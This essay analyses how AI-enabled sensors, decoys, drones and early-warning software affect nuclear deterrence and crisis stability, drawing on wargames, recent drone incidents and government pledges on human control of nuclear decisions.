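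Still, Ludvik notes that small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable and that stronger enemies have considered disarming strikes against them, but none of those crises ended in one. He attributes this partly to the weaker side's conventional forces and to alliances, norms and geography. Better sensors leave these restraints in place but remove a practical one, the attacker's inability to find the weapons, and it is hard to know how much that inability helped prevent past strikes.

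A government that merely believes its launchers are exposed may disperse them earlier in a crisis. It may also automate its response, as Horowitz expects insecure states to do.

### Decoys, tunnels and false pictures

Launcher crews change their tactics as the sensors used to find them improve. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together, so a calculation that assumes better sensors but unchanged tactics will overstate the attacker's chances. By the arithmetic above, crews may need to go unobserved for only 15 minutes.

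An old way to avoid detection is to move when no satellite is overhead. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, warned that a country that tracked American reconnaissance satellites could use their timetable to hide its forces, and pointed to Iraq's success in concealing many Scud launchers. Timing movements this way becomes harder as the number of satellites grows, because a crew that could plan a journey with an hour between passes can do little with five minutes except stay under cover.

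Tunnels can hide missile launchers from satellites. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a North Korean missile base in a mountain valley at Sangnam-ni with a hardened drive-through shelter and what analysts believe is an underground facility. If a launcher enters a tunnel with several exits, satellite images of it going in don't show where it will come out. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* says that tunnels greatly complicate the search but that it is still possible, because satellites can spot the digging, the debris, the power lines and the roads wide enough for launchers. Software that compares years of images should be good at finding these signs. It could list tunnel entrances to watch or bomb, but the list would not show which tunnels were occupied.

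Missile design can also make missiles harder to detect. Liquid-fuelled missiles may need trucks to bring fuel and oxidiser, which are visible from above. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* says that solid-fuelled missiles do not need these trucks and spend less time in the open before launch. North Korea tested its largest solid-fuelled missile, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024.

Ordinary traffic already causes many false alarms, and decoys add more. If 40 launchers shared the roads with 100,000 trucks, a classifier that recognised 95% of the launchers and mistook one truck in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 38 launchers and 100 trucks. Only about 28% of its flags would be correct. If the defender added 200 decoys and half of them fooled the classifier, the share would fall to about 16%. The attacker would then have to check or hit 238 vehicles, many of which would have moved by the time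 the weapons arrived.

Combining sensors makes decoys more expensive, because an inflatable launcher that looks right in a photograph also needs the radar reflection of a metal vehicle, a warm engine and plausible radio traffic. Jamming can drown the faint radar echo in noise, but jamming also reveals that something nearby is worth hiding. A defender could also fool the rival's classification software by painting launchers in patterns it misreads, or by fitting ordinary trucks with shapes it mistakes for launchers. The defender will rarely know exactly how that software works, so these tricks are less reliable than laboratory demonstrations suggest.

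Edward Geist thinks AI will help the hiders more than the seekers. In his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that AI may become a "fog of war machine" that lets nuclear deterrence hold by making deception more effective, rather than making the battlefield transparent, according to the summary in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Karadeniz (2025), a review of the book, describes these machines as whole systems of deception that would combine faked media, false signals and radar deception. The review also says that Geist considers total awareness unreachable because reasoning under uncertainty is fundamentally difficult.

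Geist gives strong reasons to doubt that AI will locate every launcher all the time. His argument is weaker as a forecast of who will win a particular contest, because nobody has published a test of current military classifiers against current military deception. The outcome probably differs between pairs of states. Lieber and Press themselves expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle, and a poor country may be unable to afford convincing decoys for every sensor its rival owns.

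Deception protects retaliatory forces by making surveillance less believable, but it also makes it harder for leaders to use that surveillance to calm a crisis. If a rival can park dummy launchers in a garrison, pictures of a full garrison no longer reassure anyone. If it can fake a dispersal, an alert that launchers have left their garrison may be the result of a bluff, or of a third country's forgery. A defender could limit the damage by showing a rival how many launchers it owns, as arms treaties have required, while hiding where they are.

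### Why submarines are harder to find

Satellites are little help in finding submarines at sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which considers how a state might hide computers on the seabed, explains that sunlight fades quickly in seawater and that radar satellites get almost no return from submerged objects. Satellites can watch a submarine leave port, but navies then rely mainly on sound to find it.

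Low-frequency sound can travel a very long way through water, but layers of warmer and colder water bend its path, so a microphone may pick up a distant ship and miss a much closer submarine. Waves, shipping and animals add noise. Machine learning could help to pick out a faint engine from this noise, but it cannot recover a sound that the water has bent away from the microphone.

Some analysts have predicted that swarms of cheap undersea drones would make the oceans "transparent". Horowitz and colleagues think these predictions overstate the risk. Small vehicles have little power, so their sensors have short ranges. If each vehicle could detect a submarine 5 km away, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take at least 12,700 vehicles. At 20 km, it would still take about 800. I chose these ranges as illustrations because no navy publishes the real ones, and the totals leave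 out the spare vehicles needed while others recharge.

Battery-powered vehicles also have limited endurance and must return to base. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay out for very long periods, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vehicle that hears something has to surface, use a cable or send its message as sound, which takes 20 seconds to cover 30 km and carries little data. After finding a submarine, the searchers have to confirm what it is, fix its position and hold contact until a weapon arrives, which Horowitz and colleagues say can take hours or even days. A submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 1,080 square km an hour after its pursuers lose it.

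Searchers need fewer sensors in narrow waters. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through such chokepoints to threaten their main targets. China can reach the same targets with land-based mobile missiles. British submarines leave to the north or south of Ireland, where a navy trying to detect them would probably still need many sensors, which Britain could jam, deceive or destroy.

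Other physical signals have been less promising than sound. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) reports that researchers expect very sensitive magnetic sensors to detect a submarine from six kilometres away, a shorter range than sonar offers. It also cites a judgement that quantum technology will have little effect on missile submarines.

A nuclear reactor also gives off antineutrinos, which pass through seawater almost unaffected and which no submarine can shield. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, modelled the Strait of Gibraltar as a channel six kilometres wide with one 20,000-tonne detector in the middle. A submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor, passing at 18 knots, would produce an average of about 1.6 detectable events over six hours, against 0.1 from background. If two events trigger an alarm, the detector would detect about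 51% of such transits and give a false alarm in about 0.55% of six-hour periods, or roughly once every 45 days.

A captain could make detection much less likely by slowing down. Hallsjö's basic model assumes that reactor power rises with the cube of speed, so at nine knots the submarine would produce only a quarter as many events, and by his formulas the chance of detection would drop to about 9%. The true drop may be smaller, because a real reactor also powers equipment whose demand doesn't depend on speed. Matching the Gibraltar performance across the roughly 800 km gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about 133 detectors, with a combined mass of over 2.6 million tonnes. The paper is a first feasibility estimate by an independent researcher, and even if its estimates are right, the system would detect submarines passing through a strait but could not monitor a whole ocean.

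Missile submarines may still be vulnerable. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ludvik replies that they have to rely on old cases because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing how today's submarines compare with the forces that hunt them. A navy that had learned to trail its rival's submarines would have good reason to hide it. Still, no public evidence supports the claim that any country can now detect submarines throughout an ocean, and better software alone cannot remove the obstacles of range, power and communication.

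### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has used drones against parts of Russia's nuclear forces. On 23 May 2024 a drone attack damaged a missile-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, as satellite photographs later confirmed. A few days later a drone flew towards another warning radar near Orsk, well over 1,000 km from Ukraine, but there was no clear sign of serious damage. American officials told the press they had raised concerns with Kyiv, because Russia uses these radars to watch for nuclear attack.

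The larger attack came on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service had smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks, which released them near several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, and Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters they estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of those. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire.

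SIPRI describes drones used in such attacks as AI-enabled, but people mostly controlled the drones on 1 June. Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a preplanned route. This use of autonomy, as a backup against jamming, is far more limited than a swarm that finds its own targets.

The targets were also easy to find. Warning radars are large, fixed buildings, and the bombers were parked in the open at well-known bases. The attacks showed that cheap drones can damage nuclear-related forces deep inside a country once the attacker knows where those forces are. They provide almost no evidence about finding a launcher in a forest or a submarine at sea. They also fell far short of disarming Russia, which kept its land-based missiles, its submarines and most of its bombers.

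Russia's response was violent but conventional. Since 2020, its published doctrine had allowed for possible nuclear use in response to attacks on critical military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response, and a strike on a warning radar arguably fits that description. Russia added drones to the doctrine in November 2024, six months after the radar strikes. It is unclear how much the strikes contributed to this revision, because Moscow was also trying to deter Western governments from letting Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the day after the attack on the bombers. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and described the attack as retaliation.

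Russia could tolerate these losses partly because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up the attacks. If the United States had damaged the same radar during a crisis, Russian officers would have had to consider whether it was preparing a missile attack, and they would have had one fewer radar to detect it.

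## Whether uncrewed reconnaissance reassures or provokes a rival

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American U-2 spy planes both gave leaders time to think and brought them closer to war. On 14 October a U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. Moscow did not know what the photographs had shown, so Kennedy and his advisers could argue in private for six days before he announced a naval blockade. He and several of the advisers at first favoured an air strike, so those days probably mattered a great deal.

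On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) notes that the officers acted without authority from Moscow. Kennedy said that if more planes came under fire, the United States should bomb the anti-aircraft sites. The same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

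Removing the crew from a reconnaissance aircraft makes its loss less painful for the owner, but it does not show a rival the aircraft's purpose. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba, and Charles Maultsby's U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. If Anderson's plane had been a drone, nobody would have died and Kennedy would have found the loss easier to overlook. But a drone in place of Maultsby's plane would have looked much the same on Soviet radar.

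### How watching a rival can escalate a crisis

Hersman and colleagues describe three routes by which reconnaissance can escalate a crisis: provocation, entanglement and information complexity.

Uncrewed reconnaissance provokes a rival when the rival sees it as an attack or preparation for one. Suppose the leader in the blockade crisis sends a high-altitude drone across the border to follow the eleven launchers. The rival may treat the flight as an act of war or as a search for targets. If it shoots the drone down, the leader has to accept the loss or retaliate. If it lets the drone fly on, the leader may see in the pictures a chance to destroy the launchers, an option nobody was considering when the drone took off. The rival has to allow for that possibility even if the leader sent the drone only to get warning of an attack.

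Entanglement happens when the same sensors serve conventional and nuclear missions. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear missile launches. They now support conventional operations too, which makes them worth attacking in a conventional war. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider acting against them in such a war so that its conventional missiles can reach regional targets. Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Confusion can also arise without an attack. The United States put a missile-defence radar in South Korea to guard against North Korean missiles, and Beijing objected, apparently because the radar might also observe Chinese missile tests and so weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

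Information complexity means that leaders receive more data than they can absorb or check. They may fail to decide, or fall back on what they already believed. Hersman and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated command tasks in which extra relevant information did not improve performance. Participants who received more of it said they understood the situation less well and trusted their teammates less. Leaders may also reject a correct warning from AI because they would have to defend their decision in public and could not explain how the software reached its answer.

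Indecision, the third route, is less clearly a path to war than the other two. A leader who cannot decide whether to send the drone has not provoked the rival. Hersman and colleagues reply that failing to decide is also a decision and may give the rival an advantage, but that advantage matters more once fighting has begun.

### What players in American wargames chose to send

Hersman and colleagues ran eight tabletop exercises in 2019 to see how policymakers would weigh these risks. The nearly 150 participants ranged from experienced policymakers to young researchers, and all played American officials.

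In five exercises, China had demanded that Taiwan's navy leave the Taiwan Strait, and several American satellites had stopped sending pictures of the region. In the other three, North Korea had attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and seized a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to collect information, and a policy team voted on them.

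| Proposed method | Approvals in the China scenario | Approvals in the North Korea scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI software to analyse data | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Intrusion into computer networks | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The figures for uncrewed aircraft overstate the policy teams' willingness to take risks, because those teams approved the flights only if the aircraft stayed out of the rival's airspace. They also set conditions on the AI software, such as testing it before a crisis. This caution repeatedly surprised the technology teams, and some thought it irrational. The policy teams kept asking what using a sensor would signal, while the technology teams wanted to know what it could collect.

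Policy teams considered aircraft riskier than vessels because pictures of a wrecked drone would circulate widely and the public might demand retaliation, whereas the United States could keep quiet about a lost undersea vehicle. In the China scenario, the teams approved fixed networks of undersea vehicles at chokepoints all four times, but approved autonomous undersea vehicles with advanced sensors only a third of the time. The autonomous vehicles would have gone closer to the rival's forces, so the teams may have objected to that rather than to autonomy itself.

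The teams also disagreed about whether to send crewed aircraft. Technology teams nearly always preferred drones, which could collect almost everything a crewed aircraft could without risking a pilot. Some policy teams wanted crewed aircraft because they would show resolve. In the China scenario, policy teams approved crewed stealth aircraft twice in five attempts. (For North Korea, the voting record lists one approval in three, but according to the written account there were none.) One group met soon after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019. It worried that China would find drones too tempting a target and decided to fly crewed aircraft in the disputed area first. Hersman and colleagues suspect that news of the shootdown influenced this choice.

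Players took more risks with North Korea's nuclear forces. They paid less attention to limits around its nuclear command system, and one said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about its nuclear capabilities. This is understandable in a war that has already started, but if Horowitz is right that insecure states are the most likely to adopt dangerous automation, the players took the most risks with the government that had the most reason to panic.

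Nobody played China or North Korea, so the exercises show only what Americans expected would provoke a rival. The scenarios differed in both the opponent and the stage of the conflict, so it is impossible to tell which difference changed the votes. Hersman and colleagues designed the exercises to inform discussion, not to produce replicable numbers.

### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

In *Game of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes wargames he ran to study how people react when a rival shoots down an aircraft. In autumn 2017, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played planners at an American air operations centre.

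All seven teams read that the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a US ally. Four teams read that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended an air strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that lost a crew. Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, sanctions or fighter escorts for later flights, though they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team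 agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator".

Lin-Greenberg then repeated the comparison in surveys. In one, 158 military officers responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. His doctoral thesis, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), reports results for another 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public, who read that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over international waters or territory open to all aircraft. The table shows how many chose a show of force or a limited air strike.

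| Group | Drone lost | Pilot rescued | Pilot killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 37% | 53% | 81% |
| Public | 20% | 36% | 47% |

Each of the officers' percentages comes from only about 20 people, but the larger public sample shows the same pattern. Deaths therefore don't explain all of the restraint. People seem to consider an attack on a crewed aircraft more serious even if the pilot comes home.

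Other participants had to decide what to do about an armed aircraft that was approaching an American-led coalition's base and not answering its radio. Half of them read that it was a drone and half that it had a pilot. Among the officers, 51% would have shot down the drone and 10% the crewed aircraft. Among the public, the figures were 36% and 9%. The two aircraft behaved identically in the scenario, yet officers who read about the drone were more likely to mention hostile intent. One officer suggested that the pilot of the crewed aircraft might have a broken radio.

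These results support two opposite views of drones. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. But if governments lose little when a drone is shot down, they will send more drones, and rivals will be readier to shoot them down. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this, which he calls a "moral hazard", and expects more confrontations, each less likely to spread.

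A crude estimate from the officers' answers suggests that drones would cause more air strikes than crewed aircraft, even before counting any extra flights. If 100 drones intruded, officers would shoot down about 51, and the drones' owner would launch a strike after 21% of those losses, or about 11 times. If 100 crewed aircraft intruded, officers would shoot down about 10. Even if every pilot died, the owner would launch a strike after 57% of those losses, or about six times.

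I would not put much weight on the comparison of 11 with six. The intruder was an armed aircraft near a military base, while the aircraft that was lost was unarmed and in international airspace, which gives its owner a better reason to retaliate. If officers responded to lost drones as the wargame teams did, the first figure would be zero. The calculation is still a useful warning against considering only how calmly an owner reacts to a loss.

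### Encounters since 2015

Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Moscow denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria and announced sanctions. The contrast fits Lin-Greenberg's view unusually well, though Russia could not have denied losing the jet.

Iran's attack on an American Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 fits less well. The unarmed drone was using radar and cameras to watch the area around the Strait of Hormuz. It could fly a planned route by itself under supervision from the ground. Iran claimed the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby with about 35 people on board. If so, Iran distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft,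 as the officers in the survey did.

President Trump pointed to the lack of casualties, saying "We had nobody in the drone". The United States prepared air strikes, but Trump called them off at the last minute and the military carried out a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is plausible, but the United States came close to bombing Iran over a drone, so it reacted much less calmly than the wargame teams. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so neither side had to wonder whether the drone was searching for them.

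In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska, and it later passed near the nuclear missile silos around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. American officials said it carried equipment for intercepting signals, while China called it a civilian weather balloon blown off course. The balloon was uncrewed but hardly autonomous, since it mostly drifted and had only a limited ability to steer. The Pentagon later judged that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the country.

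The United States watched the balloon for days and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February, once the debris would fall into the sea. The secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Relations took months to recover, but neither government treated the balloon as a sign of an approaching nuclear attack. It was slow and visible from the ground, and China already knew where the silos were. The refused call is more worrying, because in a faster crisis the two defence chiefs might need to talk.

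India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones against each other in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan. India said that Pakistan then sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, possibly to test Indian air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of India's Harops, Israeli-made drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. A Harop can home in on radar signals by itself or attack under an operator's control.

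Each government described the other's drones as aggression, and neither had much chance of telling a reconnaissance drone from a weapon, since a Harop can be both. Neither treated the loss of its own drones as a separate grievance. Yet the fighting grew over four days. On 10 May India struck several air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. The two sides stopped fighting that day. The United States claimed to have mediated, while India said the two militaries had settled it directly.

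This is poor evidence that drones caused the escalation, because both countries were also using missiles and aircraft. It does show that restraint over lost drones cannot contain a conflict that has other causes. The loss of a crewed aircraft had created pressure to escalate in February 2019, when Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released the pilot before any took place.

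Later in 2025 Russia tested NATO in a similar way, whether deliberately or not. Around 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September, many of them apparently unarmed decoys, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace later that month, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* illustrates Lin-Greenberg's argument with the contrast between drones and jets over NATO territory. Neither encounter led to a wider fight. But over Poland allied pilots fired on a nuclear-armed state's aircraft, and the lack of crews may have made them readier to do so.

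### Which kinds of collection alarm a rival least

The simplest protection is to keep a satellite or drone on its owner's side of the border, where the rival has less reason to shoot at it and is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The policy teams in the CSIS exercises relied heavily on this rule. But it works only if both sides agree where the border lies, and the Global Hawk was flying where the border was disputed.

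How openness affects a crisis is harder to judge. Hersman and colleagues think that monitoring could calm a crisis by confirming a rival's promises that it is not preparing to attack, and that governments should consider monitoring openly and explaining why. Even when policy teams approved small satellites, they wanted to send a diplomatic message with them. An open flight spares the rival the shock of discovering a secret one, but its owner will find a public shootdown harder to ignore, which is why the teams liked undersea vehicles. Soviet radar operators could see Maultsby's plane but did not know why it was there, so explaining a flight matters at least as much as making it visible.

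A government can be open about a flight while keeping what it learns secret. In 1962, Moscow already knew that U-2s flew over Cuba, but Kennedy's six days of private discussion depended on hiding what the photographs showed.

An unarmed drone is less threatening only if the rival knows it is unarmed. One condition in the exercises was that the United States had to signal that a drone swarm carried no weapons, but a rival in a crisis might not believe this. The signal would be more convincing if a country used different types of aircraft for watching and attacking. Weapons like the Harop remove that distinction because they do both.

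Flying reconnaissance near nuclear forces matters most when those forces depend on hiding. The balloon over Montana revealed little that would help China attack the silos, because their positions are public. A drone following the eleven launchers in the blockade crisis would show where they are, which is what an attacker needs to know. Policy teams that approved small satellites preferred to use them to watch ships first, then conventional ground forces, and nuclear forces last. A leader could follow the same principle by keeping drones over the border area to watch for an invasion and checking the garrisons by satellite, without trying to follow each launcher. This would provide less information, but it would give the rival less reason to fear a first strike.

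Nobody yet knows how much these reactions would change if drones were more autonomous. Lin-Greenberg leaves the question open, and people supervised or directly controlled most of the drones in these cases. If an autonomous drone chose its own route and strayed towards a missile base, its owner might not know why. The owner could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the flight there, but the rival would have little reason to believe it.

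## Whether promises of human control protect decision time

A government whose autonomous drone strayed towards a rival's missile base would probably break none of the promises governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons, because most of them concern only the decision to use a weapon. By the time a leader faces that decision, software may already have determined what the leader knows and how many minutes are left to decide.

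### What governments have promised

The broadest promises date from 2022. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) wrote for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promises human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promises a human "in the loop" for the same actions. Executing a decision means sending the order and firing the weapons. Informing it could include everything that shapes the leader's understanding of events, from the satellite that detects a heat source to the officer who explains it.

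Later promises are narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. In October 2026 India's representative told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Even this short statement is a change, because Indian envoys had earlier refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

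*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual US defence act, made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers sending an order but not the warning that leads to it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure. The 2022 review was only the Biden administration's policy, so the Trump administration can drop its broader wording without asking Congress.

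A Senate committee approved a stricter rule in June 2026 as part of its draft defence bill. The rule would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House had passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, but that the Senate had not yet begun to debate the committee's draft.

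The Trump administration's position is known mostly from a television interview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. This narrower rule might not cover a drone flight near a missile garrison.

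| Promise | What a person must do | Stages of the decision it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Control and take part in actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Possibly all six |
| US posture review, 2022 | Stay in the loop for the same actions | Possibly all six |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Choosing |
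| US defence act for 2025 | Take positive action in executing the president's decision | Transmitting |
| India, 2026 | Take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Choosing |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Be involved before a major military operation | Choosing |

None of these promises covers Russia, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Russia did join the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states in the P5's *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), which accepts a general responsibility to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. Zatsepina found a consensus in Russia that people should keep full control, but this is not a commitment to other governments. Israel could hardly make such a commitment without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons.

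The promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons with nobody involved, but they permit a great deal of automation. In most accounts, Perimeter left the last step to duty officers, so the Soviet Union could have claimed that the system satisfied the Biden–Xi wording.

### A leader who keeps the final choice

Suppose that on the fourth night of the blockade crisis a satellite detects a burst of heat in the area where the eleven launchers may be hidden. The software labels it a missile on a low, fast path with a 12-minute flight. Detecting and classifying it takes two minutes, and reaching the leader takes three. Sending the order and firing would take another five, so the leader has two minutes to decide. If the software had labelled it a missile on a higher path with a 20-minute flight, the leader would have had ten minutes.

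The screen shows the label but not the original signal. It leaves out the possibility of a fuel fire, which the program rated as less likely, and the option of waiting for radar, because the radar could not report before the deadline. The leader orders retaliation.

A person made the decision, so the leader kept all the narrower promises. The government may also have kept the broad promise of 2022 if an officer clicked a button to pass on the alert. The three governments did not define which actions are "critical" or what the person involved has to check. A strict reading would be hard to follow, since nobody can look at every picture that the software discards. A government might also decide that the program that first flagged the launchers was ordinary intelligence software, which the promise did not cover.

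The 2022 paper contains one promise about time, in which the three governments committed to maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". They did not specify how many minutes that meant, and they promised nothing about the time their rivals would have. A state that moves a missile submarine close to a rival's coast still keeps this promise, even though it shortens the rival's time to decide.

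### Diplomacy in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so its members adopted no joint commitment on AI in nuclear command. In October a UN General Assembly committee passed a Japan-led resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The vote was 150 to seven, with China and Russia among those opposed and the United States and France among the 25 that abstained. These divisions suggest that a worldwide agreement on nuclear command would be hard to reach, although a government could oppose this disarmament resolution and still support human control.

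Governments have discussed autonomous weapons more, also with little result. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports broad support for action in the General Assembly (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But at UN talks in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

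The United States and China have made more progress with each other, though in 2022 the Pentagon complained of little progress with Beijing on strategic dialogue and crisis management. The promise of November 2024 was the first of its kind between them, according to Biden's national security adviser in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are closely matched except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

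The channel might help in the blockade crisis if one leader could use it to ask whether a drone was acting on orders. But before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported doubts about what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control", in a sentence that did not mention military decisions. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

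### Checking and sharing warnings

A government could make the promise about "informing" more precise by requiring human confirmation at the warning stage. Before an alert reached the leader, an officer would examine the original measurement, record a judgement and only then see the software's label. The order matters because people tend to accept a machine's answer once they have seen it. American officers exposed a false alarm in November 1979 by looking at raw satellite data.

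A government could use its own records to check that officers were doing this. The Senate committee's draft would create a database of failures and near misses in military AI, which could help with these checks. Rivals could verify very little, since no military would show them how its warning system works.

The check also takes time when the leader has the least of it. If it added two minutes to Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the president would have five minutes to decide instead of seven. A government that mainly fears missing an attack would probably refuse the check. This objection is much weaker before a launch, when an analyst can spend an hour on the photograph of the eleven launchers and take away very little of the leader's time to decide.

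Exchanging warning data would give each leader a source that their own software cannot distort. The simplest version is advance notice of rocket launches, which each side can compare with what its radars later detect. Norway gave such notice in 1995, but it probably never reached the Russian radar operators.

Live data is less useful when it comes from the suspected attacker. Suppose an alarm in a crisis has a 50% chance of being real, and the rival's shared display shows no launch. If there were no attack, the display would show no launch 99% of the time. An attacker would probably falsify it, so assume it would also show no launch during 95% of attacks. The display then lowers the chance of a real attack from 50% to only about 49%.

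Shared data could help far more when the suspected attacker is a third country. In January 1978, a training run at a Soviet radar station set off an alarm of a Chinese attack. Washington would have had little reason to hide a real Chinese launch from Moscow.

### Keeping machines at a distance

Horowitz's proposed incidents agreement would apply when autonomous systems meet. Its model, the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, required captains to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks. A new agreement could set minimum distances for drones and require owners to report immediately any craft that had gone off course. Such a report would give a frightened rival an explanation before it had to choose a response.

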